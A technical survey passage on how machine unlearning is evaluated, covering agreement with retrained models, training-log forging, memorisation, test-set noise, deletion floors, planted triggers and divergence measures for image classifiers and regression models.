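The fault also depends on the direction in which the forget set pushed the model. If the forget set contained mislabelled samples and the original model was right only 10% of the time, its expected agreement would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%, below the 52% of a retrained model. Agreement can reveal remaining influence that pushes a model towards an unusual answer, but it fails when the forgotten data made the model more certain of an answer that retrained models already tend to give, as correctly labelled data usually would. If retrained models were evenly split between the two labels, every model would score 50%, no matter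 how much the forget set still influenced it.

An agreement score that is too high can indicate incomplete unlearning just as much as one that is too low. To recognise either, an evaluator has to know how retrained models vary, which requires retraining more than one.

### Agreement with any one retrained system

Cao and Yang accept an unlearned model if its predictions agree with those of any one retrained system. This rule doesn't penalize a model for noise, since the model need not match the particular retrained model that an evaluator happened to train. But it is almost impossible to check whether a neural network meets this condition.

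By Jordan's figures, if errors on different images are independent, the probability that two runs get exactly the same images wrong in a 10,000-image test set is at most e⁻⁴²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸². The errors are only approximately independent, so the exact number is unreliable, but nobody could train enough networks to find a match. The search would fail even for a retrained model, so a failed search is not evidence about whether unlearning worked. An evaluator could accept the closest match instead of a perfect one, but then the score would rise with the number of models trained for the comparison.

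A model can also pass the test without having unlearned anything. On the input with a 60 to 40 split, some retrained models give one label and some give the other, so any model passes, including the original. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extend this problem to whole models, arguing that training with or without a sample can produce the same weights. The original model would then already be a possible retrained model, and its owner could claim to have unlearned the sample without changing anything.

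Their argument is that different batches can change the weights in nearly the same way, because each training step applies the average of the changes computed from the samples in a batch. For every step that used the sample, the owner can therefore look for a batch without it that would have had almost the same effect, then replace the old batch with the new one in the training log, which lists the batches and the saved weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An auditor who repeats each step from the log would find that the new batches lead to the recorded weights, within a small tolerance for rounding error.

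They illustrate the idea with a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one that is still unused, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle intact. Forging is like painting a spare brick to look identical to the one the friend wants back.

Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make forging easier. If the change from a single sample has variance σ², the average change over a batch of b samples has variance σ²/b. The probability that this average lies more than ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²), which approaches zero as b grows. Almost any two very large batches from the same source therefore produce nearly the same step. The proof applies to data sets drawn at random from one source, with batches that can grow without limit.

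They also tested deleting one sample, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose step was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew the batches from just 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴.

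Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish unlearning by inspecting the final model, or even the sequence of models that led to it. They treat unlearning as a property of the algorithm the owner ran, and argue that an owner who claims to have unlearned data must let outsiders audit the process.

### Can an owner really forge a training log?

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) questioned how practical forging is by testing whether an auditor could tell a forged step from ordinary rounding error. They trained four kinds of network, repeated individual steps honestly and measured how far the results differed. In standard precision the difference was never more than about 10⁻⁶, and for the digit network it was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor. When they used existing forging methods to replace a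 whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than honest error in standard precision, so an auditor who knows the normal level of error would notice.

The result is less clear for a single sample, the usual case when one person requests deletion. The other samples in the batch can stay, so replacing one changes the average only slightly. The forging error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, though in one low-precision format it was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Forging was easiest when the network already fitted the sample well and learned little from it. Suitable replacements were hard to find early in training, when samples still cause large changes. Since training normally goes through the data many times, the owner would have to forge the sample every time it appears, including early on.

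The auditor's tolerance is also hard to choose. Even with settings that make training repeatable on one machine, honestly recomputing the digit network on a different type of processor gave differences of about 10⁻⁶. These differences are about as large as the best forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported. An auditor without the original hardware might have to accept errors of this size or reject genuine logs.

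An exact forgery would avoid the question of how much error to tolerate. Suliman and colleagues treat the search for one as a system of linear equations and find that infinitely many solutions may exist. But most of these are not valid training data, because a forged image must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that finding valid solutions is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

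Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They ask how much of the space of possible data consists of points that could replace a given sample in a training step with an error of at most ε. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the step. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times as strict reduces this bound by a factor of ten billion. A randomly chosen data point is therefore very unlikely to work. The forger would have to construct unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect with statistical tests.

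This result is about how rare suitable data are in individual steps. It doesn't show how hard they are to find by deliberate search, or rule out a suitable replacement among the real training samples, such as a near-duplicate photograph.

The replies make it harder to deceive an auditor who has the full training log, but they don't make agreement with any one retrained model a sound test of completeness. This test compares only predictions, and a retrained model can give the same predictions as the original without having the same weights. An outside evaluator who uses the test also has no log to inspect.

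### What a fixed seed can and cannot do

Fixing the seed removes retraining noise when training is repeated exactly, so one retrained model can serve as the reference. Suliman and colleagues found no difference when they repeated training steps with the same seed, software and hardware, provided that they switched off auto-tuning, which picks the fastest calculation method and can change the order in which numbers are added. Under these conditions an auditor can require a perfect match. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, argue for this strict rule and prove that existing forging methods cannot satisfy it.

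In unlearning, the retrained model has different training data from the original, and even a very small change to training can have a large effect. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and the same random choices, but changed one copy's weights by a tiny amount (10⁻⁷) at some point during training. The copies later disagreed on many test images if the change came early in training, but stayed close if it came later. The transition came at around 2,500 training steps for one network design and between 100 and 500 for another.

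Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found in 2021 that changing even a single bit in the starting weights caused as much disagreement as changing the seed. Jordan reproduced this result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

Removing a training sample changes every batch that contained it, often from the first pass through the data. Training can amplify these small changes, so the retrained model may end up far from the original even with the same seed, and even if the network learned very little from the sample. The disagreement between the two models combines the sample's own effect with these amplified differences. Other batches may change too, because shuffling a list with one fewer sample can reorder the others even when the seed is the same. Keeping the batches aligned and using the same seeds for both models reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

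Fixing the seed also gives a result for that seed only. On the image that splits retrained models 60 to 40, the retrained model is right with some seeds and wrong with others, and the deletion request gives no reason to prefer either. A developer who wants a good score could retrain with many seeds and report the comparison with the best match, unless the evaluator fixes the seed before seeing any results.

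## Can test-set results show that one training sample was removed?

Fixed seeds reduce retraining noise, but test-set results may still not show that one training sample was removed. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the measure from 2015 reflects the whole model's behaviour and "cannot isolate the specific influence of individual training samples". They believe an evaluator has to check that influence.

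Wang and colleagues treat accuracy comparisons as a form of the 2015 measure, so their objection covers both accuracy comparison and prediction agreement. One part of the objection, that opposite changes can cancel out, applies only to accuracy comparison. The rest applies to both, because the test set does not contain the removed sample and each total combines differences from many causes, which can't be traced from the total to a particular training sample, if any was responsible.

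Test-set results are most informative for deterministic algorithms such as naive Bayes, where any label that differs from the retrained model's means that unlearning failed. For neural networks, whether they can show that one sample was removed depends on how much that sample changes predictions on other inputs, relative to the random variation between training runs.

### Memorisation and influence

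Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured what single training images do to a classifier's labels. They define memorisation as the amount by which a sample's presence in the training data raises the chance that the model gives that same sample its training label. For sample i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

memorisation(i) = Pr[A(D) labels xᵢ as yᵢ] − Pr[A(D∖i) labels xᵢ as yᵢ].

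Here D∖i is the training data without sample i, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. Influence is the same difference for some other input x with label y:

influence(i, x) = Pr[A(D) labels x as y] − Pr[A(D∖i) labels x as y].

Memorisation is therefore a sample's influence on itself. If models label an ordinary cat photograph correctly in every run that includes it in training and in 98% of runs that leave it out, its memorisation is 0.02. If a cat photograph is mislabelled *chair*, models might predict *chair* for it in every run that includes it and in none that leave it out, so its memorisation would be 1.

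Measuring these differences directly would require retraining many times without each sample. For 50,000 samples and a standard deviation of 0.1, that comes to about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller data sets, giving every network a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so the same networks could be used to estimate the differences for all images. These estimates describe a training set of 70% of the full size, in which an image probably has fewer similar images to make up for its absence.

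They then searched for strong pairs, each made up of a training image and a test image of the same class. The training image must have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training must add at least 0.15 to the probability that the model labels the test image correctly.

| Data | Strong pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one strong influence |
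|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

About 97% of ImageNet test images do not depend strongly on any single training image, and most of the rest depend strongly on only one. Removing a randomly chosen training image is therefore unlikely to clearly affect the model's prediction on any test image.

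This is true even of images that the network has memorised. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them can appear in a strong pair. For at least 94% of the memorised images, the search found no strong influence on any test image of the same class, and their main effect was on the network's predictions for those images themselves.

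The exceptions are partly an accident of how the images were split into training and test data. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates, or from photographs taken together, that ended up in both sets. A test set without such near-duplicates would be even less sensitive to the removal of single images.

### Signal and noise in a test-set total

Feldman and Zhang also removed every training image that appeared in a strong CIFAR-100 pair and retrained. Average accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, or 254 fewer correct predictions on the 10,000 test images. The 888 strongly influenced test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so weaker effects on the others added little. At most 1,015 training images were removed, so the average loss was at least a quarter of a correct prediction per removed image. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs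 was 0.28 points, or 28 test images, which is roughly a hundred times the average loss per removed image. These were the most influential training images in the data set, and removing a typical one would have a smaller effect.

The same problem affects prediction agreement. Suppose that two retrained models disagree by chance on an average of 500 of 10,000 test inputs, a realistic level for CIFAR-10. Suppose also that an unlearning method fails to remove one influential sample, which raises the expected number of disagreements to 500.3. This would happen, for instance, if retrained models always gave one test image the same wrong label, while the unlearned model still labelled it correctly in 30% of runs.

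If disagreements on different inputs are independent, the variance of the count is at most 500 and its standard deviation at most about 22.4. The average over N pairs of models has a standard error of 22.4/√N. For the shift to equal two standard errors,

0.3 = 2 × 22.4/√N, so N ≈ 22,000.

The evaluator would need over 20,000 pairs of models to detect the remains of one sample. This assumes that every pair consists of newly trained models, including a new original model for each unlearned one, and that the evaluator already knows the noise level of 500 exactly. Estimating that level in the same experiment would take about 44,000 pairs of each kind. Even then, the test would detect the remains only about half the time, because the true shift and the detection threshold would both be two standard errors.

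If similar test images tend to change together rather than independently, the variance is larger and the evaluator needs more pairs. But if all the disagreement came from 1,000 inputs on which the models each disagree half the time, the variance would be 250, and about 11,000 pairs would be enough. Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks, so a researcher can train this many small classifiers for one study, but nobody could do so for every deletion request.

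Most of the difficulty comes from summing over the whole test set. An evaluator who knew in advance which test image to check would face a variance of at most 0.25 instead of 500, and could detect the same shift with about 11 pairs. Searching all 10,000 images afterwards for the largest change would work less well, because some images would change that much by chance. For most memorised samples, no suitable test image exists, and the natural input to check is the removed sample itself.

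### The original model as a control

When a removal hardly changes the test predictions, the original model scores well without any unlearning. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) give an example with a fairly large removal, 3,000 of the 45,000 training images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They reported results for both the original and retrained models. In one set of experiments, they chose the forget set by its entanglement with the retain set, meaning how closely the two sets of images mix in the network's internal representation.

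| Entanglement | Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| Low | Retrained | 95.1% | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| High | Original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| High | Retrained | 77.3% | 100.0% | 83.7% |

The original model's test accuracy is within 0.7 points of the retrained model's, although the original has unlearned none of the 3,000 images. Each accuracy is an average of three runs, with a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.4 to 3.5 points to either side, so the difference is too small to distinguish the two models. If an unlearning method matched the retrained model's test accuracy just as closely, that would show only that the method had not damaged test accuracy.

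Cao and Yang did not report such a control when they compared recommendations from the film recommender LensKit, but they also ran a more specific check. They reproduced a known attack that infers a user's new rating from changes in item similarities. The attack succeeded on the original system, which served as a control, and failed after unlearning because the differences it relies on were all zero.

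#### The deletion floor

In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared the original and retrained models for 200 deletions of one record each. Their data held 44,344 crystal structures, and the model predicted each crystal's formation energy, which is a number rather than a label. They used ridge regression, a linear method with an exact solution, so they could calculate each retrained model without noise from retraining.

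The deletion floor is the expected error on the deleted record when a model is retrained without it under a specified procedure. If the floor is low, the retrained model predicts the record well despite never having seen it, so a low error on that record after unlearning is not evidence that unlearning failed.

The table gives the median squared test error relative to the original model, and the median squared error on the deleted record relative to the floor.

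| Procedure | Test error / original test error | Error on deleted record / floor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| No update | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Further training on the retain set | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Newton-style update | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Random relabelling | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| SCRUB-style update | 1.001 | 1.141 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.013 | 1.645 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.083 | 3.081 |

The median test error is the same to three decimals for retraining, no update and three of the unlearning methods. Noise cannot explain this, because the reference has no random variation. Removing one record has almost no effect on the total error over 8,868 test crystals.

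The error on the deleted record does separate retraining from no update, if only slightly. For ridge regression the relation is almost exactly

error after retraining = original error / (1 − h),

where h, the record's leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and describes how strongly the record pulls the fit towards itself. A ratio of 0.932 between the squared errors corresponds to a leverage of about 0.035. Three unlearning methods have nearly the same ratio as no update, so by this measure they achieved nothing visible. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the deleted record, had a strong effect in the wrong place. It tripled the error that retraining would leave and made the test error 8.3% worse.

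Polat and colleagues also used artificial data to study why retrained models often still predict deleted records. They created families of similar records and deleted one member. When the family had no other members, the median error after retraining was 0.326 times the test error. This ratio fell to 0.041 with one relative left in the data and to 0.020 with 15. As with the ordinary cat photograph, the remaining examples support the same prediction.

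A model can have a lower floor and still be more sensitive to deletion of the record. A larger model with a weaker penalty on its weights had a lower floor for 132 of the 200 crystals, but its prediction changed more after deletion for 172 of the 200. The median change rose from 0.005 to 0.015 electronvolts per atom. A report that gives only accuracy after retraining can therefore miss sensitivity to deletion.

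Polat and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators report, for each deletion request, the errors of the original, retrained and unlearned models on the deleted record, how far deletion moves the prediction, how far the unlearned prediction is from the retrained one, and the accuracy on other data. Evaluators should also show the spread over requests, because a median can look right even when individual requests go wrong. The protocol also requires a precise description of the retraining procedure, because retraining may not remove all of a record's influence. In their own experiment, they kept the scaling of the input features fixed when they deleted a record, so the retrained model still contained that record's small contribution to the scaling.

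#### Oracle-gap recovery

Another approach builds the original model into the score. Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, studied classifiers that judge from video how engaged a person is. He looked for people whose clips might be harming the model, and removed all clips of the three people on whom it had the highest average training error. His measure, oracle-gap recovery, is

recovery = (m(U) − m(B)) / (m(O) − m(B)),

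where m is accuracy on held-out data, B the original model, U the unlearned model and O the retrained model, which he calls the oracle. The original model scores 0% and the retrained model 100%. On a data set called EngageNet the accuracies were 68.91% for B, 70.49% for U and 70.68% for O, so the recovery was 1.58/1.77, or 89.3%. On a second data set, DAiSEE, it was 92.5%. Brief further training on the retained clips recovered only 36.7% and 23.3%, although the resulting accuracies were within about 1.1 points of the retrained models'.

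The measure works only if retraining improves accuracy. If the removed data were ordinary and correct, the retrained model would usually be about as accurate as the original or slightly worse, so the denominator, which is the accuracy gained by retraining, would be close to zero or negative. A small denominator also makes the percentage unstable. EngageNet's validation set has 1,071 clips, so the 89.3% recovery corresponds to 17 of 19 clips. If the retrained model had classified two more or two fewer clips correctly, the recovery would have been 81% or 100%.

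An evaluator could build the same scale from prediction agreement, with 0% set at the original model's agreement with a retrained model and 100% at the agreement between two retrained models. This scale would fail on inputs such as the earlier one, where the original model agreed with a retrained model more often (58% of the time) than two retrained models agreed with each other (52%).

### Removals that do show in test results

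Test results are much more informative when the removed data was harmful or there was a lot of it. In Cao and Yang's test of the malware detector Zozzle, pollution of the training data cut the detection rate from 93.1% to 37.8%, and unlearning restored it. The polluted system is the original model, so it serves as the control, and its test result is very different from the clean system's. The restored detection rate is therefore good evidence for an operator who mainly wants the detector to work again.

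The restored detection rate alone would not prove that every polluted sample was gone. Small amounts of pollution had little effect on detection in the Facebook spam filter, so an operator who missed a few polluted posts could also see a normal rate.

The number of training samples removed is a poor predictor of the change in test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang estimated that removing a random 32% of the ImageNet training images lowers test accuracy by about 2.6 points, and that removing the most memorised 32% lowers it by about 3.4 points. Both drops are easy to measure, but each is the combined effect of removing several hundred thousand images.

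#### Averages and individual predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether average accuracies give a misleading picture compared with individual predictions. They combined accuracy gaps into a score called "tug-of-war" (ToW):

ToW = (1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set).

Each gap is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies, and a perfect score is 1. For CIFAR-10, they compared ToW with the percentage of images that the two models labelled differently. Besides the sets chosen by entanglement, they used forget sets of the 3,000 least memorised images, the 3,000 most memorised, and 3,000 with memorisation scores near 0.5. The table shows some of the results for the least and most memorised sets.

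| Model | ToW, least memorised | Different labels | ToW, most memorised | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.988 | 3.6% | 0.231 | 7.3% |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 6.0% | 0.760 | 7.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 4.3% | 0.661 | 12.2% |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 6.0% | 0.886 | 8.0% |

Fine-tune continues training on the retain set alone. NegGrad+ also trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and SalUn gives the forget-set images new labels and adjusts only the weights most relevant to them.

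Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two measures are consistent, because for most methods both show that highly memorised images are harder to unlearn. This supports using averages to compare the difficulty of large forget sets. The support for using them to compare methods is weaker. On the most memorised images, SalUn has the best ToW score of the eight models tested and the original model has the worst, but both differ from the retrained model on about the same share of images. From the least to the most memorised set, SalUn's ToW score improves even though its labels differ from the retrained model's on a larger share of images. One likely reason is that the forget set supplies one of the three factors in ToW but makes up only a small part of the images when individual predictions are counted.

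Some of the consistency also follows from arithmetic. With low entanglement, the retrained model was wrong on 4.9% of the 3,000 forgotten images, or about 148. The original model was right on every training image, so the two models disagreed on those 148. That is 0.33% of the 45,000 training images, which matches the disagreement Zhao and colleagues report. Their figures for the other two entanglement levels match in the same way. For the original model, the disagreement rate is therefore the accuracy gap on the forget set divided by 15, not an independent check of that gap.

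On the least memorised images, the original model had the highest ToW and the lowest disagreement of all the models compared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that leaving the model unchanged may be acceptable for such images, and their best procedure for mixed forget sets on CIFAR-10 does this for the least memorised third. This is reasonable for output labels, since retraining would hardly change them. But because the unchanged model scores so well, a high score on such a forget set is no evidence that a method removed anything.

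### Accuracy on the forget set

Many evaluators now compare accuracy on the forget set as well as the test set. This addresses the main weakness of test-set results by measuring the effect where memorisation occurs. In the high-entanglement experiment, the original and retrained models differed in accuracy by 0.7 points on the test set and 22.7 points on the forget set.

The gap on the forget set can also be larger than expected from the memorisation of the individual images. If the training data contain two nearly identical photographs, both have low memorisation, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains. But removing both can change the labels the model gives them.

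But forget-set accuracy is still an average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a forget set has 80 correctly labelled photographs and 20 mislabelled ones. The retrained model predicts the training label for all of the first group and none of the second, so its accuracy against the training labels is 80%. An unlearning method then produces a model that misclassifies ten of the correctly labelled photographs and still predicts the wrong training label for ten of the mislabelled ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, although its predictions differ from the retrained model's on 20 photographs.

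| Photographs | Retrained model gives training label | Unlearned model gives training label |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary | 80 | 70 |
| 20 mislabelled | 0 | 10 |
| All 100 | 80 | 80 |

The accuracy gap is zero, but the unlearned model gives the wrong result for 20 photographs. Its predictions for ten of them still show the effect of training on them, and its predictions for the other ten have changed in a way that retraining would not have caused. Prediction agreement on the forget set would be at most 80%, which would reveal the problem. The evaluator would still need a second retrained model to know how much disagreement to expect from noise.

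When only one sample is removed, differences cannot cancel out across samples, but a single comparison provides very little information. Suppose the original model always gives the sample its training label and retrained models do so 70% of the time, so the sample's memorisation is 0.3. An evaluator who compares the original with one retrained model would then see no difference on that sample 70% of the time.

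#### The average gap

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that most approximate methods rely on accuracy differences from retraining on the retain, forget and test sets. A common summary adds the result of a membership inference attack on the forget set and averages the four absolute differences:

average gap = (forget gap + retain gap + test gap + attack gap) / 4.

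*Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this formula, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as the metric used in recent work. Later work still uses it, for example *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which treats a small average gap as a sign of being close to the optimal solution.

Averaging again reduces the weight of the forget set. In Zhao and colleagues' low-entanglement experiment, the original model's gaps were 4.9 points on the forget set, 0 on the retain set, 0.3 on the test set and 10 for the attack, for an average of 3.8. SCRUB, a method that trains the model to change its outputs on the forget set and keep them elsewhere, had an average gap of 3.7. A reader who saw only that average might think SCRUB successful, although the original model scores almost the same. In all three entanglement experiments,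 the original model's retain and test gaps are close to zero, so two of the four gaps in the average favor leaving the model unchanged.

Some recent papers use accuracy comparisons more cautiously. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model's accuracy on forgotten and retained examples with that of a model trained only on the retain set, but warns that this second model is not a gold standard. The retained data may contain information related to the forgotten data, and training on the retained data in a different way could give a different but equally valid reference.

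Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, report the accuracy gap on the forget set but call forget-set accuracy "a poor proxy for forgetting". They removed individual images from a CIFAR-100 classifier and tested each one with a membership inference attack. For the attack, they trained 16 extra models, called shadow models, to show how outputs differ with and without a given image in the training data. The attack is meant to distinguish the unlearned model's output on a forgotten image from the retrained model's. Its score, the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

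| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 69.5% | reference |
| SalUn | 74.9% | 89.45% |
| LwU, their own method | 95.6% | 55.1% |

SalUn's accuracy is only 5.4 points from the retrained model's, but the attack separates the two well. LwU's accuracy is 26.1 points away, and the attack does little better than guessing. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that choosing by accuracy selects the wrong model.

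Their result for SalUn is good evidence that models with a small accuracy gap can still differ greatly on individual images. The result for LwU is less convincing. An attacker who checked only whether each label was right would already reach an AUC of 50% + (95.6% − 69.5%)/2, or about 63%. The 55.1% therefore reflects a limit of this particular attack, which missed a difference between LwU and retraining that is visible in the accuracy gap.

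## What traces can remain when test predictions agree?

Cao and Yang claimed that if the unlearned and retrained systems agreed on every possible input, nobody could discover the deletion by giving the unlearned system inputs or even by "observing its features, model, and training data".

The part about feeding inputs is true for someone who sees only the labels the system gives after the removal. The part about looking inside the model is false in general, as the one-word spam filter shows. Even before any removal, the filter gives every email the same label as the retrained one. But an operator who compares the filter's stored count of eight spam emails containing "prize" with the seven left in the database can see that one has disappeared.

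The claim holds for naive Bayes, where subtraction gives the same parameters as retraining, but approximate unlearning of a neural network does not guarantee this.

### Planting an effect and checking whether it is gone

A representative test set may not include the rare inputs on which the forgotten data still matters. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) prove that two simple networks can have arbitrarily close weights and test errors and still differ in ways an ordinary test misses. An attacker who slightly alters the inputs can fool one network almost always and the other almost never.

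An evaluator cannot search all inputs for such differences, but can plant a known effect in the forget set before training and check whether the model still shows it after unlearning. Cao and Yang's pollution experiments on the malware and spam detectors were an early form of this test.

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, designed a test for people who upload data to a company that trains a model on it. Each participant secretly picks a random pattern, called a trigger, and a random target label. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the trigger was four pixel values set to their maximum. The participant adds the trigger to half of their training images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, and uploads everything. A model trained on this data learns to output the target label when the trigger is present, a behavior called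 a backdoor. After requesting deletion, the participant submits new images with the trigger and counts how many get the target label.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 5% of the 500 users took part. Images with a participant's trigger got the target label 95.67% of the time if that participant's data was in the training set, and 7.75% of the time if it was not. The model was 90.54% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 91.03% for a model trained without backdoors. An ordinary test set would therefore reveal very little about these participants' data.

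Thirty queries are enough to decide whether the company deleted the data. About two of 30 triggered images should get the target label if it did, and about 29 if it did not. Suppose the participant complains when at least nine get that label. By the binomial formula, an honest company would be falsely accused less than once in a thousand cases, and a company that kept the data would go undetected with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The second figure is calculated as if the 30 answers were independent and every trigger worked as well as the average one, so the real risk for a single participant is higher. Sommer and colleagues also tested a company that uses Neural Cleanse, a defence that looks for backdoors and trains the model to ignore them. The triggers' success rate for kept data fell to 75.90%, but the calculated chance of going undetected was still only 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

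The "deleted" participants in this experiment were people whose data had never been in the training set, so the results apply to a company that actually retrains without the deleted data. With an approximate method, the trigger could stop working while the participant's other images still influenced the model. The test also can't help someone whose unmarked photographs are already in a model, because the trigger has to be in the photographs before training.

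#### Swapped labels

Goel and colleagues designed their own test for approximate methods. They swap the labels on equal numbers of training images from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and use these mislabelled images as the forget set. The original model learns to confuse the two classes, while a model retrained without the forget set confuses them only at the normal rate. After unlearning, the evaluator counts confusions on the forgotten images and on new images of the two classes. The new images show whether the model had generalised from the wrong labels as well as fitting them.

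With this test, Goel and colleagues found that methods that adjust only a network's last layer remove just a small part of the information about the forget set. They also point out that a model may have to improve to unlearn. If half of the images in each of two classes have swapped labels, the labels are effectively random, and the original model's test accuracy is close to 50%. A retrained model learns from the correctly labelled half and does much better. To match it, an unlearning method has to teach the model to tell the two classes apart, which the original never learned to do.

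#### Planted noise

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of harmful data in the training sets of image and language models. They then ran eight unlearning methods on the complete list of planted samples. None removed the effects of every kind of harmful data, and which method worked depended on the task.

One of their tests needs no retrained model. Before training, the evaluator adds random noise ξ to an image and keeps a copy of the noise. After unlearning, the evaluator computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the clean image would increase the model's error fastest, and then

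I = (g · ξ) / (s × |g|),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and |g| is the length of g. If the model has never seen the noise, g has nothing to do with ξ, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy image creates a dependence between them, which shifts the average of I over all the noisy images away from 0. With 400 noisy images, the average has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence that the noise had left a trace.

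Variation between retraining runs does not obscure this result, because the expected value is 0 for any model that never saw the planted noise, whatever its random seed. But the evaluator needs access to the model's gradients, which few companies give to outsiders.

An unlearning method has failed on the planted data if the planted effect survives. The effect's disappearance is harder to generalize to other samples, because triggers and swapped labels are unusual, and a method that removes their effects may still leave traces of an ordinary photograph.

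### The same label with different confidence

Traces can also remain on inputs that the evaluator does test. Suppose a classifier has only the labels *cat* and *dog*. For a forgotten photograph of a cat, the unlearned model outputs *cat* with a confidence of 0.99 and the retrained model outputs *cat* with 0.55. Completeness counts this as agreement. But the unlearned model is still about as confident as a model that had trained on the photograph, and membership inference attacks use this kind of confidence to infer what a model was trained on.

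The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities, not just the highest one. If the unlearned model U gives the labels probabilities u₁, …, uₖ and the retrained model R gives them r₁, …, rₖ, then

KL(U, R) = u₁ ln(u₁/r₁) + … + uₖ ln(uₖ/rₖ).

For the cat photograph this is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.55) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.45) ≈ 0.54. In the other direction, KL(R, U) is 1.39, so an evaluator has to state which direction they used. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions. It compares each model with their average M:

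JS(U, R) = ½ KL(U, M) + ½ KL(R, M).

Here M gives *cat* 0.77 and *dog* 0.23, and the JS divergence is 0.17.

Another common measure is activation distance. Despite its name, it compares the models' final probabilities rather than activations inside the network, as Cosma and Finke (2026) point out in *RULER*. For each example in the forget set, evaluators calculate the distance between the two models' label probabilities, then average these distances. Some evaluators sum the absolute differences between the probabilities, and others use the straight-line distance.

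| Measure | Value for the cat photograph | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| KL(U, R) | 0.54 | 0 to infinity |
| KL(R, U) | 1.39 | 0 to infinity |
| JS divergence | 0.17 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Activation distance, absolute differences | 0.88 | 0 to 2 |
| Activation distance, straight line | 0.62 | 0 to 1.41 |

The activation distance is the easiest to interpret, but it barely changes when very small probabilities differ. Suppose the retrained model gives *dog* a probability of 0.01. If the unlearned model's probability for *dog* falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the activation distance stays at about 0.02, while KL(R, U) more than doubles, from 0.036 to 0.082. The KL divergence is therefore better for detecting a model that has become far too certain. But if one model gives a label almost no probability, that single label can dominate the average KL divergence over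 a data set. The JS divergence avoids this because it has an upper limit.

#### Retraining noise in confidences

Retraining noise affects all these measures, but differently from how it affects labels. If two retrained models give *cat* confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, their labels disagree, but their JS divergence is only 0.0002. Comparing confidences therefore avoids some of the noise from inputs near the boundary between two labels. But two retrained neural networks almost never give exactly equal confidences, so even perfect unlearning would usually leave a distance above zero. An evaluator needs the distance between two retrained models as a baseline.

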